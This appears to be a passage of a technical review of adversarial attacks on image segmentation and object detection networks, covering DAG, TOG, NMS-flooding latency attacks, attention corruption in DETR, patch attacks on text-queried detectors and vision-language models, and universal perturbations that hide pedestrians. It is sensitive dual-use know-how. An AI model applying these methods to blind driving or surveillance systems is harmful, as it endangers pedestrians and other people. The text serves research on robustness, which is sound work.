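1. Run the model and find the active set, the targets that it still classifies correctly.
2. Add up the gradients for the active set, in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Rescale the sum so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 levels, and add it to the image.
4. Stop if the active set is empty, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection.

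A target leaves the active set as soon as it is misclassified, even if its new label is not the assigned class that the attack was pushing it toward. It rejoins the set if a later step restores the correct label.

The rescaling also differs from PGD, which moves nearly every pixel value by the same amount at each step. DAG preserves the proportions of the gradient, so most values move by much less than 0.5 per step. It has no perturbation budget, so only the number of steps limits the total change. Attacks on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone took 41 steps on average, enough to change a value by at most about 21 levels. The typical change was far smaller, with a root mean square of about 0.4 levels per pixel. Saving the image as whole numbers would round many such changes away. Xie and colleagues report that clipping values to the 0–255 range did little harm, but they don't discuss rounding.

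### Why boxes are harder than pixels

DAG can target every pixel in segmentation, but in detection it has to choose which boxes to target, because an image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes, too many to include. Xie and colleagues found that attacking only the 300 or so proposals that the detector makes for the original image can fail. The region proposal network also processes the attacked image and may produce new proposals, which the second stage can still classify correctly.

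Xie and colleagues solved this by attacking a much denser set of boxes. The region proposal network has its own NMS step, which normally deletes a proposal if its IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7. While computing the perturbation, they raised this threshold to 0.9, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000.

If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted sideways from the other, NMS with a threshold of 0.7 deletes the lower-scoring box when the shift is less than about 18 pixels. With a threshold of 0.9, the limit is about 5 pixels. The boxes that survive at 0.9 are so close together that a new proposal on an object is probably within a few pixels of one DAG has already attacked, and the error tends to carry over to the new proposal. Of the surviving boxes, DAG keeps only those that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and give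 that object's class a confidence above 0.1.

The attack grew stronger as the threshold rose, but it needed more steps. Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks. Their step counts support this only weakly, averaging 41 and 47 for two detectors and 32 and 54 for two segmentation networks.

The table shows their white-box results on Pascal VOC images, as mIoU for the segmentation networks (FCN) and mAP for the detectors (Faster R-CNN). The last column gives the results of the shuffling control, in which they rearranged the rows and columns of each perturbation.

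| Network | Original | Attacked | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet backbone | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG backbone | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

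More training data didn't protect the detectors. With either backbone, the detector trained on both years' images scored higher before the attack than the one trained on fewer images, but lower after it.

### One-stage detectors and the objectness score

One-stage detectors avoid the problem of shifting proposals. YOLOv3 divides the image into grids of several resolutions and predicts a few candidate boxes for each cell. Every candidate has coordinates, an objectness score and class probabilities. The number and layout of the candidates are the same for images of the same size, so an attack can include all of them.

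Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built a family of attacks on YOLOv3's training loss, which has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{prob}}$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is large when a candidate that should hold an object has a low objectness score, and $L_{\text{noobj}}$ is large when a candidate that should be empty has a high one. $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures errors in position and size, $L_{\text{prob}}$ measures errors in class, and the two $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. The attacks all run PGD on this loss. They differ in which output they treat as correct and in whether they raise or lower the loss.

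In a vanishing attack, the attacker sets the correct output to "no objects" and lowers the loss. Three of the four parts are then zero, because they count only candidates that should hold an object. Only $L_{\text{noobj}}$ remains, so the attack pushes every objectness score towards zero. In a fabrication attack, the attacker treats the detector's normal output as correct and raises the loss. Nearly all candidates in a typical image are empty, so filling them with phantom objects is an effective way to raise it. In a mislabelling attack, the attacker keeps the boxes, replaces each class with a wrong one, and lowers the loss.

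Chow and colleagues limited the perturbation to about 8/255 and used only ten steps. For the wrong label, they tried both the class the model scored second highest and the class it scored lowest. The table gives the mAP after the attack.

| Detector and dataset | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second choice | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
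| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

Vanishing attacks worked less well on SSD, possibly because SSD has no separate objectness score. It treats background as one more class, so an attacker can't remove a candidate detection by lowering a single score.

A later test of TOG gave much weaker results. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for a different software library and ran it on COCO with ten steps and a slightly larger budget of 10/255. The vanishing attack lowered their YOLOv3's mAP from 52.8% to 32.1%, whereas Chow and colleagues had reached 0.51%. An untargeted version was the strongest attack in their comparison, and it lowered mAP to 21.7%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their version may differ from the original, and they used different model weights.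 The gap is so large that the implementation probably matters as much as the method, so a weak result from a rewritten attack is poor evidence that a detector is robust.

### Flooding non-maximum suppression

Fabricated boxes also slow detection. In the worst case, NMS compares every candidate with every other, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

The first latency attacks on neural networks, called sponge examples, increased the network's own energy use and running time. They had less effect on vision models, where most internal values are non-zero even for ordinary images. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) gives this as the reason attackers turned to NMS. An earlier attack, Daedalus, had already got many boxes past NMS by shrinking them until they barely overlapped, but its goal was false detections. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022)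 made delay the goal. Its single universal perturbation adds phantom objects while preserving the original detections, to keep the attack unnoticed for longer.

According to *Overload* (2023), both methods require heavy computation because they need gradients for the overlap between every pair of boxes. The *Overload* attack concentrates on increasing the number of candidates. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that it raised the processing time for a single image up to tenfold.

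Their survey also shows a trade-off between delay and stealth. In its most aggressive setting, an attack called Groundswell raised the number of candidates in a small YOLOv5 model 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but raised total processing time only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before the attack. A stealthier setting preserved 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds.

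Monteuuis and colleagues doubt that such attacks matter much in practice. Their EVADE study tested four NMS attacks on 15 YOLO models and found that a perturbation computed for one YOLO version or model size failed on others. The models also limit how many candidates reach NMS, to 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. When NMS ran on a GPU, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, the delay could reach two seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8.

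Gu, Gao and colleagues accept much of this but point out that EVADE calculated the delays from timings on synthetic boxes rather than measuring each attack on each device. They also question its main countermeasure, which lowers the maximum number of final detections from 300 to 10. That limit applies after NMS, so it protects later stages but does not reduce the work NMS has to do.

### Detectors without duplicate removal

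Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer-based RT-DETR don't use NMS. They evaluate a fixed number of candidates, 8,400 or 300 depending on the design, and take the same time whatever the image contains. But many systems pass the boxes to a tracker, which matches them with objects from earlier frames, and the computation this takes still grows with the number of boxes.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attack this later stage. A count of boxes above the confidence threshold changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a smooth version:

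$$\text{count} \approx \sum_i \sigma\big(50\,(c_i - 0.25)\big)$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of candidate $i$, 0.25 is the threshold, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A candidate at 0.24 counts as 0.38 of a box and one at 0.26 as 0.62, so the gradient favours candidates close to the threshold. A second term rewards boxes that lie far apart, because the tracker has to follow these as separate objects. RT-DETR resisted this version, so for that model the attack raises each candidate's confidence towards a fixed level above the threshold.

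On a small computer like those used in vehicles and robots, the detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, universal perturbations increased the combined running time of the detector and a common tracker, ByteTrack, by 9% to 47%, but every frame still met the 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, the system with YOLOv10 became 6.9 times slower and missed 62% of its deadlines. With a different tracker, the slowdown reached 13.5 times and every frame was late. Serious delays therefore required four times the usual budget and full access to the detector.

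Transformer detectors also seemed harder to fool in a white-box test by Nguyen and colleagues. At 10/255, DETR lost only 8% of its mAP, while Faster R-CNN lost 17% and one version of YOLOv3 lost 23%. The test used EBAD, an attack designed for black-box use with several surrogate models. But in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu adapted standard attacks, including PGD, to DETR and its variants, and found these models highly vulnerable. They concluded that attention, the mechanism that distinguishes transformers, offers no extra protection.

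Attention lets each location in the image draw information from others. In DETR, the backbone's features pass through a stack of attention layers called the encoder, and a second stack, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to produce boxes. In each encoder layer, every location has a row of scores, one for each location it could draw from, and the model turns that row into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

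Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attack these scores directly in *Corrupting Attention*. For each location inside a detected object, they choose a corrupted version of the location's row of scores and use PGD to bring the real scores as close to that version as possible. Their loss doesn't use boxes or classes. One corrupted version, dispersion, sets all scores equal, so each location draws equally from the whole image. Another, re-ranking, reverses the order of the scores. In the example, the location with a weight of 0.94 would instead get the smallest weight, about 0.01.

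With a perturbation size of 8/255 and ten steps, dispersion cut DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1% to 0.97%, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9%. Re-ranking cut mAP from 56.8% to 1.44% on DINO, a newer transformer detector in which each location draws from only a few others. The strongest earlier attack, AFOG (Yahn and colleagues, 2025), reduced mAP to 4.1% on DETR and 7.3% on DINO. The margin on DINO is partly due to choosing the best of four corrupted versions. Jayasundara and colleagues used dispersion on eight models and beat AFOG on seven, by 0.6 to 4.3 points.

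They argue that the weakness lies in attention itself, since all four corrupted versions did severe damage. The experiments don't quite establish this, because the perturbation reaches the encoder through the backbone and so also changes the features that attention combines. The study has no comparison attack aimed at those features alone. The results do show that DETR's small loss in the earlier test came from a weak attack.

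In the same study, DAG, an older attack, left DETR at 28.6% mAP despite having twice the perturbation budget and five times as many steps. The DAG perturbation came from a surrogate model, so this result mostly reflects how poorly perturbations from older detectors transfer to DETR, rather than how weak older attacks are.

### Detectors that take text queries

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever the user types, such as "person" or "red suitcase", and have no fixed list of classes. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes how Grounding DINO, a widely used example, works. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and further layers combine the two. The text helps select which parts of the image to examine, and the model then matches the regions it finds to the words of the query.

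An attacker can hide an object by lowering the similarity between its region and the text query. The perturbation is then specific to the words in that query. Whether a pattern computed for "person" also works against the query "pedestrian" depends on how similarly the model represents the two words.

*Robust Onion* (2026) found that the text did little to help the detector recover once ordinary noise and distortion had degraded the visual features. The study did not cover adversarial perturbations, but these damage the same features.

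In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared text-queried and conventional detectors under white-box attack. They computed one adversarial patch per model and inserted it digitally on the chest or middle of each person. They also tested small vision-language models, which write out box coordinates as text. The attack on these models lowered the probability of the token that begins a box. To separate the effect of the patch's pattern from that of covering part of the body, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch.

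The table shows, as percentages, how often the patch then made the model fail and how often the failure was that the model returned no box. In the remaining failures, it returned a box in the wrong place. Each patch came from images in COCO, VOC and a set of T-shirt photographs. The first two columns of results are for unused images from those sources, and the last two are for street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset.

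| Model | Failures, familiar sources | No box | Failures, Waymo | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (fixed classes) | 78.3 | 72.8 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| RT-DETRv2 (fixed classes) | 61.9 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World (text query) | 18.2 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny (text query) | 63.6 | 49.4 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO Base (text query) | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57.7 | 56.7 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
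| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 0.0 |

Taking text queries doesn't by itself make a detector robust. YOLO-World resisted the patches well, but Grounding DINO Tiny failed about as often as RT-DETRv2 on familiar sources. The comparison also slightly favours the text-queried detectors, because Liang and colleagues accepted boxes from them at a confidence of 0.3 but required 0.5 from the others. An attacker had to push the text-queried detectors' scores lower to keep a person from being detected.

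On the Waymo images, Grounding DINO usually drew a box on the patch or elsewhere in the scene, and rarely returned no box. Qwen3-VL always returned a box, even when the attack succeeded. Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box potentially more dangerous than a missing one, because the software that receives a well-formed box has no sign that anything is wrong.

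## Universal perturbations against semantic segmentation

Most attacks described so far need a new perturbation for every image, so they are of little use to an attacker who can't see the image in advance or has no time to run the computation. A universal perturbation can be computed once and then applied to different images.

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues computed universal perturbations that caused specific errors in a network's segmentation. One made the network produce nearly the same false street scene for any photograph, and another removed most of the pedestrian pixels from its output.

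### Why one pattern might not have been enough

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already computed universal perturbations for classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, which starts with an empty perturbation and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation changes the classifier's label for an image, the procedure moves on. Otherwise it adds the smallest further change that does so, then shrinks the total back to the size limit. It stops once the perturbation fools the classifier on a chosen share of the images.

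This works because a classifier's decision boundaries, where its predicted class changes, have related shapes around different images. According to Chaubey and colleagues, a relatively small set of directions captures much of that relation, so a step in one well-chosen direction can move many images across a boundary.

An attacker has to change half a million labels in a segmentation network's output, rather than a classifier's single label, and can't change them independently because neighbouring labels share most of their input. Metzen and colleagues reasoned that this probably leaves fewer perturbations that work even for a single image, which made it more surprising to find a perturbation that works for nearly all images.

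The procedure for classifiers also didn't let the attacker choose which wrong label the model would predict. And because a perturbation for a large image has so many free values, it might fit the training images but fail on new ones.

### Static and dynamic targets

Metzen and colleagues gave the attacker two possible goals. With a static target, the attacker wants the network to produce the same label map for every image. This would suit an attack on a fixed surveillance camera, where the attacker could make the network repeat its output for an empty jewellery shop while burglars are inside.

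Cityscapes has no fixed-camera scenes, so "Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation" tests a harder version of the attack. It tries to make the network produce the label map of one street in Mönchengladbach for every other image in the dataset.

A static target would look wrong from a moving car because the scene keeps changing. A dynamic target instead follows the real scene but leaves out one class, in this case pedestrians. The attacker takes the network's prediction for the unperturbed image and replaces each pedestrian label with the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. All other labels stay the same, and the attacker doesn't need the true labels.

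### How the attack works

The attack is a targeted version of PGD that averages the gradient over $m$ training images:

$$\delta^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(n)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(x_k+\delta^{(n)},\,y_k\big)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta^{(n)}$ is the perturbation after $n$ steps, $x_k$ is the $k$-th training image and $y_k$ is its target label map. As in PGD, $L$ is the loss and $\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}$ limits every value to the budget. The step size $\alpha$ is one intensity level and the attack takes 60 steps. At a budget of 10/255, a value can reach its limit in ten steps, which leaves fifty for corrections.

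Suppose three images give gradients of +3, −1 and −1 for the same pixel value. The average is positive, so the attack lowers the value, although raising it would help with two of the three images. The perturbation is a compromise that gives more weight to images with large gradients.

For the dynamic target, the attacker also has to balance hiding pedestrians against preserving the rest of the scene. A weight $\omega$ controls this:

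$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\omega\sum_{i\ \text{pedestrian}} L_i + (1-\omega)\sum_{i\ \text{other}} L_i\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and $L_i$ is the cross-entropy between the output at pixel $i$ and its target label. If pedestrians cover 1% of an image, the other pixels outnumber them 99 to 1 and dominate an unweighted loss. With $\omega = 0.9999$, the value that Metzen and colleagues chose, each pedestrian pixel counts as much as 9,999 others. As a group, the pedestrian pixels then outweigh the rest by about 100 to 1.

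As in untargeted attacks, pixels whose labels have already changed can make it harder to change the rest. The attack therefore sets a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicts the target label with confidence above 0.75. A pixel given its target label with confidence 0.6 still contributes to the loss, so the attack keeps trying to raise that confidence.

The cut-off also makes such an extreme $\omega$ workable. Once all pedestrian pixels have passed 0.75, only the background contributes to the loss. Its tiny weight doesn't reduce the step size, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

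The last addition limits overfitting. A perturbation for a 1024-by-512 colour image has about 1.57 million free values, but only 1,700 Cityscapes training images contain pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues therefore computed a smaller pattern and tiled it across the image. A 512-by-512 tile fits twice, which halves the number of free values. The attack averages the gradient over both copies as well as over the training images, so the same pattern has to work in both halves of the image.

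### Results on Cityscapes

The target network was FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network whose mIoU was 64.8% without an attack. The static attack used all 2,975 training images, with no weighting and no tile. The dynamic attack used the 1,700 images with pedestrians, the 512-by-512 tile and $\omega = 0.9999$.

In the table, "match" is the percentage of all pixels that received the static target's label. "Hidden" is the percentage of pedestrian pixels that received a label other than pedestrian, and "kept" is the percentage of non-pedestrian pixels that kept their normal label. The validation images were not used to compute the perturbations.

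| Budget | Match, training | Match, validation | Hidden, training | Hidden, validation | Kept, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 40 | 34 | 94 |
| 5/255 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 93 | 81 | 85 |
| 10/255 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 100 | 92 | 86 |
| 20/255 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 100 | 93 | 87 |

The static attack worked almost as well on new images as on the training images, even without a tile. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of images and to the target being the same for all of them.

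The lower match figures probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. Street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings or sky above, so two of them would match at many pixels without any attack. This matters much less for the 91.0% match at 10/255.

For the dynamic target, the budget was the main limit at 2/255 and 5/255, where the attack failed to hide all pedestrian pixels even on the training images. From 10/255 upwards, it hid practically all of them on the training images, so the pixels it missed on new images were a result of overfitting. Doubling the budget to 20/255 hardly reduced these misses. Smaller tiles did reduce them, but preserved less of the background.

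The weight $\omega$ involves the same trade-off between hiding pedestrians and preserving the background. At 10/255, the perturbation computed with the unweighted loss hid 41% of pedestrian pixels in the validation images and preserved 96% of the rest. With $\omega = 0.99$ the figures were 83% and 91%, and with 0.9999 they were 92% and 86%. Perturbations computed for each image separately achieved both goals almost perfectly, so the main drawback of a universal perturbation is greater damage to the background.

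That damage makes the attack easier to notice. Changing 14% of the background in a 1024-by-512 image means about 70,000 wrong pixels, and Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy output would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection. The scores also count pixels rather than pedestrians, so an attack that hides 92% of pedestrian pixels may hide some pedestrians completely but leave fragments of others that a braking system could still use.

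### The perturbation as a faint second image

The static perturbation looks like its target. Buildings and fences appear in it as mostly horizontal and vertical edges, and a person can easily recognise the layout of the Mönchengladbach street. When the network receives the perturbation without a photograph, its output strongly resembles the target map.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits the networks' ability to respond to structure even when contrast is low. Training encourages this ability because a network should recognise a building in fog or at dusk as well as in sunlight. A faint pattern with the right structure may then outweigh the high-contrast scene that a person sees. Metzen and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

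Later work on classifiers is consistent with this idea. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) cropped regions from a universal perturbation and gave them to a classifier, which labelled them as objects such as brain coral and a puck. Lee et al. describe the perturbation as behaving like an image itself, with content strong enough to steer the prediction.

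### New images and a new network

Metzen and colleagues then tried the Cityscapes perturbations on CamVid, another set of driving scenes, without retuning them. The static perturbation gave 78% of pixels their target label, compared with 91.0% on Cityscapes. The dynamic one was also somewhat less effective than on Cityscapes, hiding 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and keeping 79.6% of the background.

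The static perturbation had a different effect on PSPNet, a network with another architecture. It practically destroyed PSPNet's output, lowering its IoU on Cityscapes from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU between that output and the intended street scene was only 9.5%. An attacker without access to the target network could therefore have used the perturbation to disrupt its segmentation, but not to make it show an empty street.

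### Perturbations computed without the target's training images

The averaged attack needs hundreds or thousands of images similar to those the target will process. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this requirement. Their attack ignores the labels and tries to make the network's internal layers respond as strongly as possible to the perturbation alone:

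$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lVert a_i(\delta)\rVert_2$$

where $a_i(\delta)$ is the list of activations (the values a layer passes on) at layer $i$, and $K$ is the number of layers included. Lowering this loss raises the activations. Because of the logarithm, doubling the activations of a weak layer counts as much as doubling those of a strong one, so the attack has a reason to disturb every layer. When someone later adds the perturbation to a photograph, these false responses mix with the real ones and corrupt the features that the next layer receives.

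The perturbation's values quickly reached the maximum allowed size, after which clipping undid most further updates. Mopuri and colleagues therefore halved the whole perturbation whenever this happened, which preserved its pattern and left room for further updates.

The other problem was that the network received only values between −10 and 10 during the computation, whereas a photograph has values from 0 to 255. A pattern that strongly activates the network on its own may have little effect when added to such a strong signal. Adding random noise with the same average and range as real images made the perturbation more effective in most cases. The attack still uses 1,000 unrelated photographs to determine when to stop.

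The table shows mIoU on Pascal VOC images at a budget of 10/255, with the random noise included in the computation. The control perturbation has random values within the same budget.

| Network | No attack | Random control | Data-free perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet backbone | 46.21 | 45.72 | 10.37 |
| FCN-8s, VGG backbone | 65.49 | 64.34 | 39.08 |
| DeepLab, VGG backbone | 62.10 | 61.13 | 35.41 |
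| DeepLab, ResNet-101 backbone, several image scales | 74.94 | 73.42 | 58.66 |

The attack nearly disabled the oldest network, but the newest kept more than three quarters of its score. Mopuri and colleagues used no data, but they computed each perturbation on the same network they attacked, so these are white-box results.

Real training images did not always improve the attack. On the DeepLab network with the VGG backbone, replacing the random noise with VOC images reduced the change in the network's output, measured by mIoU against its normal output, from 59% to 45%. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the background class, which covers 65.4% of the pixels in the VOC training set. The attack mostly learned to disturb background features, but 20 of the 21 classes averaged in the mIoU are objects.

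They then selected 2,833 images in which background covered less than half the picture, and the change rose to 67%. With these images, the mIoU of FCN-8s fell to 28.05%, 11 points lower than with random noise.

Data-free attacks have since become much stronger against classifiers. Lee and colleagues' method uses crops of the developing perturbation in place of the missing images. It changed the predicted labels of 90% of ImageNet images on average over five networks, compared with 71% for Mopuri and colleagues' attack. These tests covered only classifiers, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to segmentation.

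### Perturbations from a generator network

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a second network, the generator, to produce the perturbation. The generator turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which the attack scales to the budget and adds to training images. Training uses the target network's loss on these images to update the generator's weights, rather than updating the perturbation's values directly. After training, the attacker needs only the generator's output.

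A generator can also take the image as input and produce a separate perturbation for each one. Poursaeed and colleagues trained both kinds, so their results directly measure how much effectiveness an attack loses by using one perturbation for every image. For the static target, they used the same label map and type of network as Metzen and colleagues.

| Attack on FCN-8s, Cityscapes | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
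|---|---|---|---|
| Static target, match: averaged gradient (Metzen and colleagues) | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| Static target, match: universal, from generator | 79.5 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Static target, match: per image, from generator | 87.0 | 96.3 | 98.2 |
| Untargeted, remaining mIoU: universal, from generator | 12.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Untargeted, remaining mIoU: per image, from generator | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

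The two universal methods are within about a point of each other on the static target, so the generator brought little improvement there. In the untargeted attack at 10/255, one fixed pattern reduced mIoU to 4.0%, only 1.9 points above the result with a separate perturbation for each image. However, the per-image generator produces its perturbation in a single pass, and a long PGD run on each image might reduce mIoU further.

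An attack tailored to each image is not necessarily stronger than a universal one. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a generator to produce a perturbation for each image that removes people and riders from the output of an FCN-8s. With a budget of 10/255 on Cityscapes, the generator's perturbations changed 74.7% of the targeted pixels and preserved 91.4% of the others. At the same budget, Metzen and colleagues' universal perturbation with $\omega = 0.99$ preserved about as much of the background and hid 83% of pedestrian pixels.

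The two studies used separately trained networks and hid slightly different classes, so the gap is only approximate. The generator's size seems to have been the main limit. Chen and colleagues reached a success rate of 96% with a generator about fifty times as large.

In *Improving transferability of generated universal adversarial perturbations for image classification and segmentation*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2022) used a generator to create perturbations meant to also work on networks other than the one used to compute them. Their method relies on the similarity between the first layers of different networks.

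### PB-UAP: using the way segmentation models read context

In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier universal attacks were too similar to the classification attacks they came from. A segmentation network relies on context, so it can smooth over a perturbation inside a large, uniform object. Their attack combines three losses to overcome this.

The first loss is a weighted cross-entropy over the pixels, similar to SegPGD's. The second pushes the network's output away from its normal output. The third uses a wavelet transform to separate an image into coarse structure and fine detail, and rewards changes to the coarse part.

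The wavelet transform is linear, so the difference between the coarse parts of the attacked and original images is the coarse part of the perturbation. The third loss therefore favours broad patches over fine grain, whatever the photograph shows. In the simplest wavelet, the coarse part comes from averages over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. A block with changes of +10, −10, −10 and +10 averages to zero and adds nothing to the difference, while a block with four changes of +10 averages to +10.

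The text describing the first loss weights correctly classified pixels by 0.3 and misclassified ones by 0.7, the reverse of SegPGD's priority, but the names of the two terms in the formula imply that these weights are swapped. It is unclear which version produced the results.

Song and colleagues attacked three convolutional architectures, each with a small backbone (MobileNet) and a larger one (ResNet50), with perturbations limited to 10/255. The table gives the mIoU. "Best earlier attack" is the lowest mIoU among the five other methods they tried on VOC.

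| Network | VOC, no attack | VOC, best earlier attack | VOC, PB-UAP | Cityscapes, no attack | Cityscapes, PB-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, MobileNet | 66.65 | 33.30 | 10.48 | 56.91 | 6.02 |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | 71.58 | 44.20 | 16.54 | 60.58 | 8.60 |
| DeepLabv1, MobileNet | 53.50 | 24.35 | 9.73 | 56.49 | 6.61 |
| DeepLabv1, ResNet50 | 58.90 | 33.96 | 14.25 | 60.27 | 8.71 |
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | 70.62 | 40.73 | 12.19 | 61.94 | 3.17 |
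| DeepLabv3+, ResNet50 | 71.37 | 49.84 | 18.77 | 64.67 | 4.41 |

PB-UAP did more damage on Cityscapes than on VOC with every network. Cityscapes' street scenes resemble one another far more than VOC's images of animals, furniture and vehicles do, which may make it easier for one perturbation to work on all of them. The larger backbone was slightly more robust each time.

The lead over earlier attacks is large, but the comparison is not demanding. Two of the five rivals, SegPGD and its variant TranSegPGD, were designed for single images. Another, an early data-free attack, changed DeepLabv1's mIoU by at most 0.01 points. In Mopuri and colleagues' tests, even random noise lowered other networks' mIoU by about a point, so the data-free attack may not have run properly. The comparison also leaves out the methods of Metzen and colleagues and of Poursaeed and colleagues.

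The older results suggest a smaller advance. In 2017, the static perturbation computed on FCN-8s had already reduced a PSPNet to 8.8% on Cityscapes, although it had a different objective. PB-UAP, with full access to the network it attacked, reduced a PSPNet with a ResNet50 backbone to 8.6%. The comparison is rough because the two PSPNets differed in training and normal accuracy.

### Transformer segmentation models

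All the segmentation networks attacked in these studies are convolutional, whereas many newer ones are transformers. Results for per-image perturbations suggest that the difference matters. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), PGD perturbations computed on an FCN reduced seven other convolutional networks to between 3% and 8% mIoU on Cityscapes, while two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, kept 34% and 42%. This result doesn't show how well a transformer would withstand a perturbation computed on it directly.

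Universal perturbations work against some transformers. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed one for SAM2, a model that segments whatever object a user indicates. *OmniPatch* (2026) instead uses a single visible patch intended to work on both transformer and convolutional segmentation models.

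## Universal perturbations against detectors, trackers and prompt-driven segmenters

The universal perturbations of Metzen and colleagues had to work on many photographs, but the network always did the same task, giving each pixel one of 19 fixed labels. In video, a perturbation has to work on frame after frame, because object trackers can recover from a few bad frames. Some newer segmentation models also take a prompt, such as a point, a box or a phrase, and outline whatever the user asks for. An attacker who computes a perturbation for these models in advance knows neither the image nor the prompt, so a universal perturbation also has to work for every prompt and every type of prompt.

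### Hiding objects and inventing them

*G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) extended universal perturbations to detectors that use a region proposal network. Another early method, Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), adapts the original procedure for classifiers, which builds the perturbation one image at a time. In U-DOS, each addition is meant to stop the detector from finding anything in the current image.

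Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a simplified U-DOS to find which objects are hardest to hide. They attacked a Faster R-CNN on COCO images and computed a separate perturbation for each of five categories. They kept only images in which the detector found at least one object of the category before the attack, so its ordinary misses didn't count as successful attacks.

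When Teli and Oh varied the size of the perturbation, people were the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. Only the first place is firm, because stop signs rose to second on one of their two measures when they varied the number of steps instead. They leave the cause open, but COCO has 64,115 training samples with people and only 1,734 with stop signs, so the detector was trained on far more examples of people. One of the measures also counts an image as blinded only if the detector misses every object of the category, which is harder in a crowd.

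A universal perturbation can also add objects. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) describes patterns that make a detector report a chosen object, such as a person or a rider, in images the attacker did not use to create the patterns. The patterns succeeded more often on BDD100K, a driving dataset, than on COCO, probably because driving scenes resemble one another. The outline of the chosen object is recognisable in the pattern, as a faint street was in the static perturbation against segmentation.

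### One pattern for a whole video clip

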